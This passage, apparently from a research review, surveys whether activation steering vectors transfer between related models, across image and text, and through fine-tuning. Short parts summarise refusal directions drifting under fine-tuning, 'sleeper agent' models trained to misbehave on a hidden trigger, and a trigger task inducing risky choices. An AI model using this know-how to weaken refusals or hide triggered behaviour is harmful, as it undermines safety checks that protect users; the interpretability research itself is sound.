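These maps even worked on vectors made from stories. When Ministral-3's story vectors were mapped into Qwen3-VL and added to its image tokens, they raised the intended emotion by 2.83 with the face map and 3.01 with the ImageNet map. This transfer changed both the model and the modality. The mapped vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.21 and 0.29 with Qwen3-VL's own story vectors.

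An average increase can hide failures for single emotions. Qwen3-VL's native disgust vector changed the predicted emotion to disgust on only 32 of 3,500 faces, while the vectors for the other five emotions succeeded on 14% to 60%. A mapped vector that recovered most of the disgust vector's effect would still not be useful.

Mapping did not help between InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Their image vectors already had a cosine similarity of 0.71 and their story vectors 0.93, and image vectors transferred without a map recovered 96% to 97% of the native effect. This is probably because both language models are based on Qwen3, and their separate multimodal training evidently left the coordinates mostly unchanged.

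For this pair, the fitted rotation weakened steering. The face map raised the cosine between image vectors from 0.71 to 0.83, but their steering effect fell slightly. For story vectors, it cut the cosine from 0.93 to 0.27, and the effect in Qwen3-VL fell from 4.45 to 3.13. This is probably partly because 3,000 pictures can fix a rotation on at most 2,999 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the fit sends the remaining 1,097 or more in arbitrary directions. A story vector with a large component in those dimensions gets scrambled, even though it would have worked without a map. Leaving those dimensions unchanged would be a better default for models that share a backbone. Xing and colleagues do something similar in their five-emotion fits, choosing the solution closest to no change.

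They also aligned all three models to a common space and averaged their vectors into one consensus vector per emotion. The consensus vectors still steered the intended emotions when carried into Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, which have different widths and were not included in the average. With a common space, each new model needs only one map instead of one for every existing model.

### Fitted maps across a single connector

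No published study seems to have compared Jacobian vectors, fitted maps and unchanged reuse across one model's own connector. The Qwen3-VL test comes closest, but its rotation and ridge map also had to account for differences between two separately trained models. Their gap to the native Jacobian vector therefore doesn't measure what a fitted map would lose at the connector alone.

Within a single model, a map from the encoder to the language model would be easier to fit but less useful. Every picture in LLaVA-1.5 provides 576 matched pairs of a patch and its image token, so there is plenty of data. But the connector already carries an encoder edit across exactly, whereas a ridge map fitted over many pictures gives only a linear approximation.

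A fitted map is more useful for carrying a vector from the language model back into the encoder, since the connector can't be run in reverse. One could regress patch features on image tokens and apply the resulting map to a vector extracted from image tokens. This would be an alternative to the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian, and it might well be more robust, because ridge regression favours directions that occur in real pictures. It should still fail for a concept that rarely appears in the pictures used to fit the map. Applying the map to a vector extracted from text would be riskier still, since much of that vector may lie outside the space that image tokens occupy.

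The map could also be fitted on steering vectors and their measured effects, as *Steering Awareness* does between two layers of a text model. Its map reached a cosine of 0.85 on new concepts. A control that predicted the same displacement for every concept scored 0.31, so part of the map's score did not depend on which concept was added. Any such test should include this control.

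## Comparisons of a vector before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so a steering vector from the parent may work in it without a fitted map. Separately trained models need such a map because their coordinates aren't aligned. A full test measures three effects: the old vector's in the parent, the old vector's in the fine-tuned model, and that of a fresh vector extracted from the fine-tuned model. Recovery is the old vector's effect in the fine-tuned model divided by the fresh vector's effect there. Retention is the old vector's effect in the fine-tuned model divided by its effect in the parent. The two ratios can differ because fine-tuning may make the fresh vector stronger or weaker than the old one was in the parent. Much of the available evidence comes from probes and sparse autoencoders and doesn't involve steering.

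### An early test on Llama 2

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to learn steering vectors for Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained each vector so that adding it to the model would make responses with a chosen behaviour more likely than responses with the opposite behaviour, and subtracting it would do the reverse. Four of the vectors controlled personas, such as seeking power or wealth.

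Cao and colleagues then added the same vectors to two models related to that chat model. Vicuna-7b-v1.5 shares its Llama 2 base but was fine-tuned separately, on conversations that users had shared online. Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat was made by fine-tuning the chat model itself on Chinese instructions with LoRA. The vectors worked in both models, judging by GPT-4's ratings of how strongly the answers showed each persona. The test questions for the Chinese model were translated into Chinese, so vectors learned from English responses also steered answers to Chinese prompts.

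Gradient descent fits a vector to the exact weights of the layers after it, so this transfer is slightly more impressive than it would be for a mean-difference vector. But Cao and colleagues didn't learn fresh vectors in either related model, so we don't know how much of a fresh vector's effect the transferred one recovers. Training on Chinese instructions also has little to do with seeking power, so this was probably an easy case for transfer.

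### Whether coordinates stay in place

A steering vector from before fine-tuning can work unchanged only if the fine-tuned model still uses roughly the same coordinates. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney first tested a model whose coordinates had changed. In a copy of a base model, he shuffled the residual stream's coordinates, flipped signs at random, and changed the weights to match, so that the copy still computed the same function. He then took a LoRA adapter trained on the original model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and moved it into the copy. The table gives the adapter's accuracy.

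| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled copy without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs flipped to match | 0.944 | 0.950 |

When the order was correct but the signs were ignored, Qwen did no better than with no adapter. In TinyLlama, vectors for sentiment, flattery and refusal kept their full effect when Sweeney carried them over with the correct signs.

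These results confirm the algebra of his theorem but don't test the effects of training. They matter for compressed models because tools such as QuaRot rotate the residual stream to make a model easier to run at low precision. A vector from the original model should therefore need the same rotation before it works in the compressed copy.

To test whether real training leaves coordinates in place, Sweeney ran the same text through a base model and its descendant, correlated the coordinates of one with those of the other, and looked for the best one-to-one matching. If coordinates stay in place, each one should match itself. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had further pretraining on mathematics, 96.2% did. All of them did between the base and instruction-tuned versions of several small models, and between TinyLlama and two versions with further pretraining, one on mathematics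 and code and one on Chinese.

The matching can also identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and each coordinate matched the same coordinate in both models. The share of coordinates that matched themselves was 90% to 92% for comparisons with the other Qwen2.5 models of that size, and only 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, from the previous generation.

A coordinate can keep its position after fine-tuning and still behave differently. Between the Qwen2.5 base and Math models, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. The high matching rates therefore show that a descendant model's coordinates don't need relabelling, but they don't show that a vector from the original model keeps its effect.

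Separately pretrained models have very few coordinates in common. Sweeney kept only coordinates that matched the same partner, with the same sign, on several kinds of text. This left 28 of 896 coordinates between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 15 of 1,536 between the 1.5B versions, and 10 of 2,048 between two pretraining runs of TinyLlama. Some coordinates had the opposite sign from their partners, and this reflected a real difference between the models. When a coordinate in one 0.5B model and its partner in the other were both pushed, the resulting changes in output scores had a correlation of 0.185 if the push followed the fitted sign and −0.010 if it ignored the sign.

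A steering vector usually spreads over all the coordinates, so a few reliable coordinates aren't enough to transfer it. For the 1.5B pair, a ridge map explained 47% of the variance on new text, while the best relabelling of coordinates did worse than always predicting the average. Transferring a steering vector between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 therefore requires a fitted map, as it would between unrelated models.

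### A sentiment vector in real descendants

Sweeney also swapped steering vectors between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math descendant. He extracted a sentiment vector from layer 14 of each model and measured how much each one shifted the log-probability of positive continuations relative to negative ones. Both ratios can be calculated from his figures.

| Vector from | Effect in its own model | Effect in the other model | Retention | Recovery |
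|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.433 | 1.176 | 82% | 69% |
| Math | 1.716 | 0.938 | 55% | 65% |

In the Math model, the base vector recovered 69% of the fresh vector's effect and kept 82% of its own effect in the base model. About half of the 31% shortfall from the fresh vector arises because sentiment steering is stronger in the Math model than in the base model.

A fitted rotation raised recovery to 78% for transfer from base to Math, but lowered it to 55% for transfer from Math to base. Fitting also introduces errors. One fit between these models produced 29 sign flips, none of which reappeared on all four sets of text. With only one vector tested at one layer, these differences are too small to favor the rotation over reusing the vector unchanged.

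A second experiment covers more models but is harder to interpret. Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B nine times each, with three random seeds each for encyclopedia text, code and mathematics. He relabelled the coordinates at the start of each run and saved the model every two steps. To move a sentiment vector from one finished run to another, he matched coordinates between successive saved models and combined the resulting maps.

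| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after 200 steps | 103.6% | 99.1% |
| Recovery after 1,500 steps | 80.5% | 68.4% |
| Coordinates mapped correctly after 200 steps | 96.2% | 88.6% |
| Coordinates mapped correctly after 1,500 steps | 91.1% | 66.9% |

Steering weakened with longer training, but the map also got worse over the same period, and a bad map weakens a vector even if the models haven't diverged. Sweeney recorded the starting relabellings, which remained exact throughout, but didn't report steering results with them. The experiment is good evidence that a sentiment vector still works after 200 steps of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the later decline comes from training. Sweeney tested only sentiment and left out cases in which the fresh vector had almost no effect.

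### A fine-tuned model that redirects a vector

*Steering Awareness* is a counterexample to simple reuse. It fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a rank-32 LoRA adapter to respond in a particular way when someone injects a concept vector at layer 28. It then fitted its map from injected vectors to the displacements at layer 41, once with the adapter off and once with it on.

The two maps predicted about equally well on concepts outside the fit, with a cosine between predicted and real displacement of 0.79 for the base model and 0.83 for the tuned one. Adding the base model's predicted displacement at layer 41 of the tuned model did not produce the trained response, but adding the tuned model's own predicted displacement did. The adapter had changed the displacement that the same vector produces in the later layers.

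A map fitted before fine-tuning can be inaccurate afterward, even if it was very accurate when fitted. The same should apply to an averaged Jacobian, and therefore to J-lens vectors, which depend on every layer between the steering point and the output. A mean difference is computed only from activations at its own layer, though its effect also depends on later layers. This adapter is an extreme case because its training targeted the response to injected vectors, which fine-tuning on customer emails or medical images does not.

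### An adapter trained around fixed directions

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tuned a language model to suit a fixed set of directions. They inserted a frozen sparse autoencoder into the model, then trained LoRA adapters to compensate for the autoencoder's reconstruction errors and restore the model's original predictions.

A steering test in Gemma-2-2B used the autoencoder's features for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. The test amplified each feature's component in both the original and the adapted model, with the strength tuned separately for each, and measured how much more likely texts about that topic became on a scale from 0 to 100. The adapted model gained 2.5 points more than the original for Trump and 0.4 to 1.0 points more for the other three topics. All four 90% intervals excluded zero, though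 barely for machine learning (0.86 ± 0.82). Unrelated texts did not become noticeably more likely.

These gains are small and cover only four features, but they show that LoRA fine-tuning does not necessarily spoil an existing direction and can make it slightly more useful. The training objective was unusually favourable to this result because it rewarded the model for working well with the frozen directions and for staying close to its original predictions.

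Chen and colleagues also found that adapting only the first layer after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that adapters just after the steering point matter most for how a model responds to a vector.

### Probes and refusal directions

In the broadest comparison of old and new directions, Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned version of each base and to a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples produced with DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos measured the probes' AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and the angle between the old and new mean differences.

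| Base model | AUC in base | Reasoning model: angle, AUC change | Instruction-tuned model: angle, AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

The probes barely lost accuracy, and the size of the angle didn't predict how much their accuracy changed. An angle of 35 degrees has a cosine of 0.82, far higher than the cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 between text and image emotion vectors that steered well in Qwen3-VL. Rotations of this size are therefore unlikely to ruin steering, though this is an inference because Tsatsos did no steering.

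The scores did shift, however. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A probe can therefore rank prompts as well as before even when its old threshold no longer fits. Methods such as MARS, which switch steering on at a threshold, may need a new threshold after fine-tuning even if the vector still works.

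A probe can also fail on new data for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore checks that its probes generalise within the original model before applying them, without retraining them, to fine-tuned versions. The same check makes sense for steering vectors.

Fine-tuning's effect on refusal causes the most concern. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs, re-extracting the refusal direction during training. The direction drifted from the original in all three models, changing most sharply in the first epoch. The drift was strong in the layers near the output.

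To reduce the drift, Du and colleagues added a penalty for changes in each training example's component along the original direction. A mild penalty made the models safer without hurting task performance, but a strong one hurt it. This is useful for anyone who controls the fine-tuning and wants to keep an old vector. The penalty preserves what the old direction measures, but the effect of adding the vector could still change. Drift doesn't show whether the old vector has stopped working either, since a freshly extracted direction can move while the old vector keeps working. To tell these cases apart, they would have needed to steer the tuned models with both directions.

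The kind of training also seems to matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared refusal directions between base models and several post-trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. According to Tsatsos's summary, the way a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method, and some methods create a distinct mechanism. A refusal vector from the base model would then act on a mechanism that the post-trained model relies on less.

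A shared base model helps directions transfer even when fine-tuning adds hidden behaviour. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detect the trigger worked across models with different hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base.

### Autoencoder features

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers have often tried to reuse a base model's autoencoder on models derived from it. Tsatsos summarises two such studies. Kissane and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But on the original Gemma 2B, the base autoencoder reconstructed the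 chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse in newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The old features remained relevant but activated in different patterns.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which writes by gradually filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. The base model's autoencoder worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as a newly trained one in five of the six layers tested, and the two clearly differed only at the deepest layer. This result and the strong drift of refusal directions near the output suggest that vectors found before fine-tuning are safer to reuse in the middle layers than in the last ones.

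Heavier training does more damage. When Sweeney used an autoencoder from Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Math model, it captured only about a third of the variance in the activations, while a newly trained one captured two thirds. But the base model's sentiment vector kept 82% of its effect in the Math model, so individual directions can still work when the autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly.

Fine-tuning on one subject may leave most features largely unchanged. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and measured how far each feature at layer 25 shifted. A small subset shifted most, and setting those features to zero while the model solved mathematics problems linked them to mathematical reasoning. This would support reusing vectors for unrelated concepts, such as politeness, after training on mathematics.

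The probe results differ from this. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is long or begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as the safety direction. Both findings can be true, because distillation on 800,000 samples is a much bigger intervention than brief fine-tuning on mathematics. After extensive training, the vector for an unrelated concept is probably no safer to reuse than any other.

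### LoRA rank and training length

There is little evidence on whether higher-rank adapters do more damage to old vectors, though they might, because a higher rank allows an adapter to respond to more input directions. Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks reliably reduced the loss with the frozen autoencoder inserted, but their training was meant to accommodate the old directions. The rank-32 adapter in *Steering Awareness* was large enough to redirect injected vectors in a 9-billion-parameter model. Rank only sets a limit on how much an adapter can change, and the actual change depends on the data, the learning rate and the layers it modifies.

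The number of training steps is also only a rough guide to how much a vector changes. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that the activations of models trained from these bases by reinforcement learning alone had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A long run of reinforcement learning could therefore leave a vector almost unchanged, while one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning moved the refusal direction noticeably.

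Some readouts keep working through most of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes at one checkpoint to predict later checkpoints' benchmark performance. In Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. In a different model, the AUC of a LoRA-based probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 between checkpoints. These probes track task success rather than a concept, so they are only loosely relevant to steering, but the results suggest that a readout's durability depends on how it is built as well as on the amount of training.

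Comparing activations on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning is easy and probably more informative than the adapter's rank or the number of training steps. But even if the activations have high cosine similarity, the model may respond differently to a particular steering vector.

### Vision-language models

No published study seems to have taken a steering vector from a vision-language model, fine-tuned that model with LoRA, and compared the old vector with a new one extracted afterward on image tokens. Several studies come close. Khayatan and colleagues measured how concepts shift in such a model during fine-tuning, and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to track changes in features. Gan and colleagues found that their text vectors still worked after multimodal training, but mostly on text tokens.

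The best evidence on image tokens comes from InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which are both built on Qwen3. Xing and colleagues swapped emotion vectors between the two models without a map and with almost no loss. Each model had been through its own large multimodal training, far more than a typical LoRA run, so reusing vectors after light fine-tuning looks promising, at least for emotions.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model with LoRA at several ranks and steers it at different layers and strengths. The same set-up could directly test how rank affects how well a base-model vector works after fine-tuning, by steering the model at each rank with that vector and with one newly extracted from the fine-tuned model.

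Such a test should also vary where the adapters are placed, because adapters in the encoder or connector run before the vector is added in the language model and never act on it.

### Conditions that favour reuse

The evidence that steering vectors transfer between models is strongest when the models share a base. Such models keep the same coordinates, and persona, sentiment and emotion vectors all worked in models that shared a base with the one they came from. Emotion vectors transferred unchanged between models without a shared base had no effect.

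Vectors should also be easier to reuse after light fine-tuning, but there is less evidence for this. The 200-step sentiment results support it directly. It is an inference that vectors steadily lose their effect as training continues, because the 1,500-step results also include errors in the map. An adapter that acts almost like a constant added vector, as some do in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), should disturb other vectors less.

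The claim that old vectors still work for concepts unrelated to the fine-tuning is mostly inferred from the feature shifts after mathematics training and the theory of low-rank updates. Nobody has fine-tuned one model on several subjects and steered it with the same set of old vectors. The need to retest a vector is clearer when fine-tuning targets the behaviour it controls, as safety training does for refusal. A vector also needs retesting if it is used near the output, if the model has had extensive further training, or if its threshold was set before fine-tuning.

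## Studies in which fine-tuning acts like an added vector

Steering vectors computed before fine-tuning may still work afterward because fine-tuning shifts almost every activation in the same direction. Most steering vectors are computed from differences between activations, and those differences barely change if an adapter adds nearly the same vector for every input. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that fine-tuning often works roughly this way, but they didn't test its effect on older steering vectors.

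### What cancels in the subtraction

Take one layer and split the change that fine-tuning makes there into two parts:

h_tuned(x) = h(x) + c + e(x)

Here c is the average change over all inputs, and e(x) is whatever is left for the input x. Extracting the mean difference again in the tuned model gives

v_tuned = v + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the averages of e over the inputs with and without the concept. The constant c enters both averages, so it cancels. If e(x) is zero for every input, the new vector is identical to the old one.

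A shift that depends on the concept doesn't cancel. If fine-tuning adds c⁺ to inputs with the concept and c⁻ to the others, the new vector is v + c⁺ − c⁻. This can change the vector's direction even when all the shifts point the same way. Suppose v = (4, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 12) to inputs with the concept and (0, 8) to inputs without it. The shifts have a cosine similarity of 1, and the constant (0, 10) accounts for 96% of their average squared length. Yet the new vector is (4, 4), 45 degrees from the old one. When v is short compared with the shifts, a slight difference between them can rotate the vector by a large angle.

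A constant shift c adds the same number, wᵀc, to every score from a probe w. That would explain why Tsatsos's probes kept their accuracy while their thresholds no longer fit. But the mean differences also rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, so the shift can't have been entirely constant.

The cancellation also applies only to the extracted vector. Later layers still receive the shift c, so fine-tuning can change what the vector does when added. For example, if fine-tuning has already made a model refuse almost everything, adding a refusal vector has little further effect.

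### How constant the change is

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured this in 18 language models. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 17 tasks with fixed answers, such as classifying news articles, and on nine behaviours. The behaviours include four traits (such as answering in French), three simple transformations of the input (such as copying it) and two arbitrary maps (such as a letter cipher). For an adapted matrix with update ΔW, whose inputs z have the average μ, the split is exact:

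ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is constant and the second depends on the input. Gröger and colleagues ran the models with only one of the two terms and measured how the activations after each layer had moved.

| | 17 tasks | 9 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between each input's shift and the average shift | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| The same for an adapter with random weights | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Constant part's share of the squared length | 83% | 71% |
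| Improvement kept with the constant part alone | 85% | 86% |
| Improvement kept without the constant part | 61% | 26% to 57%, by type |

The constant part of the shift is clearly enough on its own to produce most of the improvement. The high cosines are less impressive, because an adapter with random weights produces nearly the same values. The inputs to a layer resemble one another, so almost any matrix maps them to similar outputs. The cancellation works regardless of why the shift is constant. However, a steering vector can still rotate considerably when the constant share is 83%, as the example with 96% shows.

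On the tasks, the part that depends on the input also did well by itself, keeping 61% of the improvement. Two other ways of removing the constant part left 84% and 75%. The two parts seem largely interchangeable there, so one can't conclude that the adapter works only through the constant part.

Gröger and colleagues tested how much rotation a vector can tolerate. They trained one constant vector per layer for each behaviour, then rotated these vectors away from their trained directions. The vectors kept at least 90% of their effect up to 34 degrees and half of it up to 50 degrees. Most of the rotations Tsatsos measured were within 34 degrees. For the four traits, however, rotating a vector towards another trait's vector lowered the limits to 13 and 26 degrees. An old vector may therefore fail after a fairly small rotation if fine-tuning has moved the concept towards a competing behaviour.

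### Vectors taken from an adapter

If an adapter mostly adds one vector, we should be able to extract that vector and use it without the adapter. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* tests this on models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to quite different questions. For example, training on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities can teach a model to name the real city that "City 12345" stands for.

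The researchers trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, each on a single MLP matrix in one layer. They recorded the vector the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. So the adapter had learned a single direction, but the amount it added could vary between tokens and even change sign. Such an adapter can change a mean difference, as in the example above.

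The extracted steering vector was either the average of the adapter's added vectors, each first scaled to length one, or their first principal component. Its length was set from the average amount the adapter adds along that direction. In a task where the model must describe the function 3x + 2 after seeing only its inputs and outputs, the extracted vectors matched the adapter at early layers. However, their results varied more and they generalised less well.

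Vectors trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both failed the main test. On the function tasks, separate training runs produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so a trained vector can work as well as an adapter without resembling the shift the adapter makes.

The trigger task also shows that the same vector can have different effects on different inputs. On new examples similar to the training data, adding a fixed vector at the last token made the model choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Restoring the original attention queries at that token broke this behaviour, so the vector probably worked by changing what the token attends to. A constant shift from fine-tuning could similarly change how later layers respond to an old steering vector.

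Kunda and colleagues extracted vectors by differentiating activations with respect to an adapter's scale. They trained adapters for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three models, then used a classifier to count how many answers showed each requested style, alone or combined with others.

| | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
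| Mean differences | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Vectors from the adapters | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| The adapters themselves | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |

Training a correction that makes the combined adapters behave more linearly raised the extracted vectors' average to 46.4%, far above mean differences but well below the adapters. Part of the gap to the adapters arises because the vectors acted at one layer and the adapters at all of them, not because of input dependence. Before the correction, the vectors' advantage over mean differences was 31 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 6 points in Gemma-4-E2B.

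### Reinforcement learning in image generators

The strongest results for constant vectors come from diffusion transformers, which generate images or video by removing noise over many steps. Developers often train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for qualities such as legible text. Every prompt asks for different words, so this training might require changes that depend on the prompt.

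*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compares eight diffusion transformers tuned with reinforcement learning with their original versions. The researchers froze each original, added a vector after every block, and trained the vectors to make the original's prediction at each denoising step match the tuned model's, without using the reward. The vectors could differ between image and text tokens and between stages of denoising, but not between prompts or positions in the picture. They recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain in the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in the two video models.

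Simply adding the average change in activations worked much less well:

| What the reward measures | Average change | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objects and arrangement | 12% | 96% |
| Legible text | 22% | 94% |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 61% | 91% |

Only the first column bears on the cancellation argument, since the average change is c. For legible text, the researchers removed the part of the fitted vectors that points along the average change, and the rest kept 96% of their gain. The fitted vectors evidently reach the same result in a different way. They show how much a constant can do, but they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself adds one.

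The frozen model makes the effect of the added vectors specific to each prompt. Image tokens attend to text tokens, and the vectors change the information they receive. When the researchers restored the original text keys and values for the image tokens, only 20.5% of the gain in legible text remained. The same intervention left 26.4% of the gain in the model trained with reinforcement learning, so both gains depend on changes in what image tokens receive from text tokens.

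Constant vectors did less well when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model to draw a new subject. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people and 73% to 95% for four other subjects. A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters recovered more, whereas after reinforcement learning such an adapter had shown no clear advantage over the vectors.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. They trained models to give one of three answers depending on the number of vowels in the input, a count that a linear probe could not read from the original activations. Constant vectors scored 36% and 37% in two models, close to the 33% expected by chance, while rank-64 adapters reached 52% and 55%. A constant vector can steer a model towards something it already represents, but seems unable to add information the model lacks. Fine-tuning that teaches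 new content is therefore less likely to leave existing steering vectors unaffected than fine-tuning that changes style or preferences.

### Concept shifts in LLaVA

Khayatan and colleagues looked for concept-dependent shifts in a vision-language model. They fine-tuned the language model in LLaVA-1.5 with rank-128 LoRA adapters on three sets of image captions: about 27,000 that mention places, 21,000 that mention colours and 5,000 that mention sentiments.

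To find concepts, they choose a word such as "dog" and collect the activation at that word for many images. They sort these activations into 20 clusters and treat each cluster's average, uₖ, as a concept. They label each concept with the words that have the highest output scores for its average. They repeat this in the fine-tuned model, then pair each original concept with the most similar fine-tuned one.

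Fine-tuning refined some concepts and replaced others. After training on places, one concept's labels changed from "photograph", "slice", "plate" and "hand" to "plate", "table", "piece" and "restaurant". Another's changed from "large", "shot", "middle" and "photograph" to "zoo", "bunch", "green" and "forest".

A constant shift could produce this variety, even though the variety looks like evidence against one. Adding the same place-like vector to every activation would put place words among every concept's labels, and would most easily replace the original labels that had low scores. The labels describe averages, which include c, whereas a steering vector depends on the differences between averages, where c cancels.

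For each concept, Khayatan and colleagues compute a shift vector from the images in its cluster:

Δₖ = average of (bₘ − aₘ) over the images m in cluster k

where aₘ and bₘ are the activations for image m before and after fine-tuning. They add Δₖ to the original concept and compare the result with its tuned counterpart. Across 14 words, most shifted concepts shared more labels with their tuned counterparts than the original concepts did, though the match was only partial.

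This test is weaker evidence about steering than it seems. Since uₖ is the average of aₘ over the cluster, uₖ + Δₖ is the average of bₘ over the same images. It would match the tuned concept exactly if the tuned model sorted the images into the same clusters, so the remaining mismatch comes from images changing clusters. This also explains why adding Δₖ without rescaling it gave the best or very nearly the best match.

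A more useful measurement is the average cosine between each image's shift and Δₖ, which shows how consistently the images in a cluster moved. It ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. The higher it was, the closer adding Δₖ tended to bring the original concept to the tuned one, with correlations of 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments. Images of the same concept therefore move in broadly similar directions, but a steering vector from concept i to concept j changes by Δⱼ − Δᵢ, so whether different concepts move alike matters more. Anyone with both models can compute Δⱼ − Δᵢ from the same activations and compare its length with that of the old vector.

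Khayatan and colleagues also steered the original LLaVA towards the three themes used for fine-tuning. For each theme, they made a vector by subtracting the average activation for random captions from the average for captions with the theme. The number of captions that mention colours rose from 1,309 to 2,561 and the number that mention places from 430 to 796, but the number with sentiments rose only from 2 to 48. A single vector can imitate the first two kinds of tuning at least roughly.

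Vectors for particular answers were less selective. In questions about images, a vector from "white" to "black" produced 441 more "black" answers but only 98 fewer "white" ones, so most of the new "black" answers must have replaced answers other than "white". In another test, using separate vectors for different concepts made 632 of 794 gendered captions neutral, compared with 232 when one vector was used for all captions.

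### Where vectors and weight updates differ

A linear layer computes Wh + b, and steering its output with a vector v at strength m gives Wh + b + mv. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as changing the bias b, so every added vector is also a small weight update, though not all weight updates amount to adding a fixed vector.

Adila and colleagues prove a more general difference. They consider a block whose output is x + W₂F(x), where x is the input carried past the MLP by the skip connection and F(x) is the MLP's hidden features. Fine-tuning W₂ changes only the second term, whereas steering in their proof multiplies the whole output by a matrix and so changes both terms together. Neither method can produce every combination of x and F(x).

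For example, let x be a single number, let W₂ be 1, and let F be the ReLU function. The output is 2x for positive x and x for negative x. Raising W₂ to 2 changes the output to 3x for positive x and leaves it at x for negative x. Scaling the original output and adding a constant can't produce this change, because scaling keeps the two slopes in a 2 to 1 ratio and adding a constant changes neither slope. An old steering vector also has a different effect on the fine-tuned block, since adding a small δ to a positive input now changes the output by 3δ instead of 2δ.

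The steering in this proof depends on the input, so a fixed vector is even more limited. But the proof covers only one block with fixed hidden features, and it shows that the two methods differ, not by how much. Measuring the difference requires training both. When Adila and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer, its accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The gap averaged about 2 points on commonsense and science questions, and about 4 points on maths problems and nested list operations.

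Gröger and colleagues found no such gap. Their constant vectors averaged 74.6% on the 17 tasks, against 74.5% for LoRA. In those tasks, the model only has to choose among given answers, and a constant vector may achieve that more easily than it could make the model work through a calculation.

They did find a small gap on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model write about each of 500 concepts. A language model scores Gemma-2-2B's answers on whether they contain the concept, address the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

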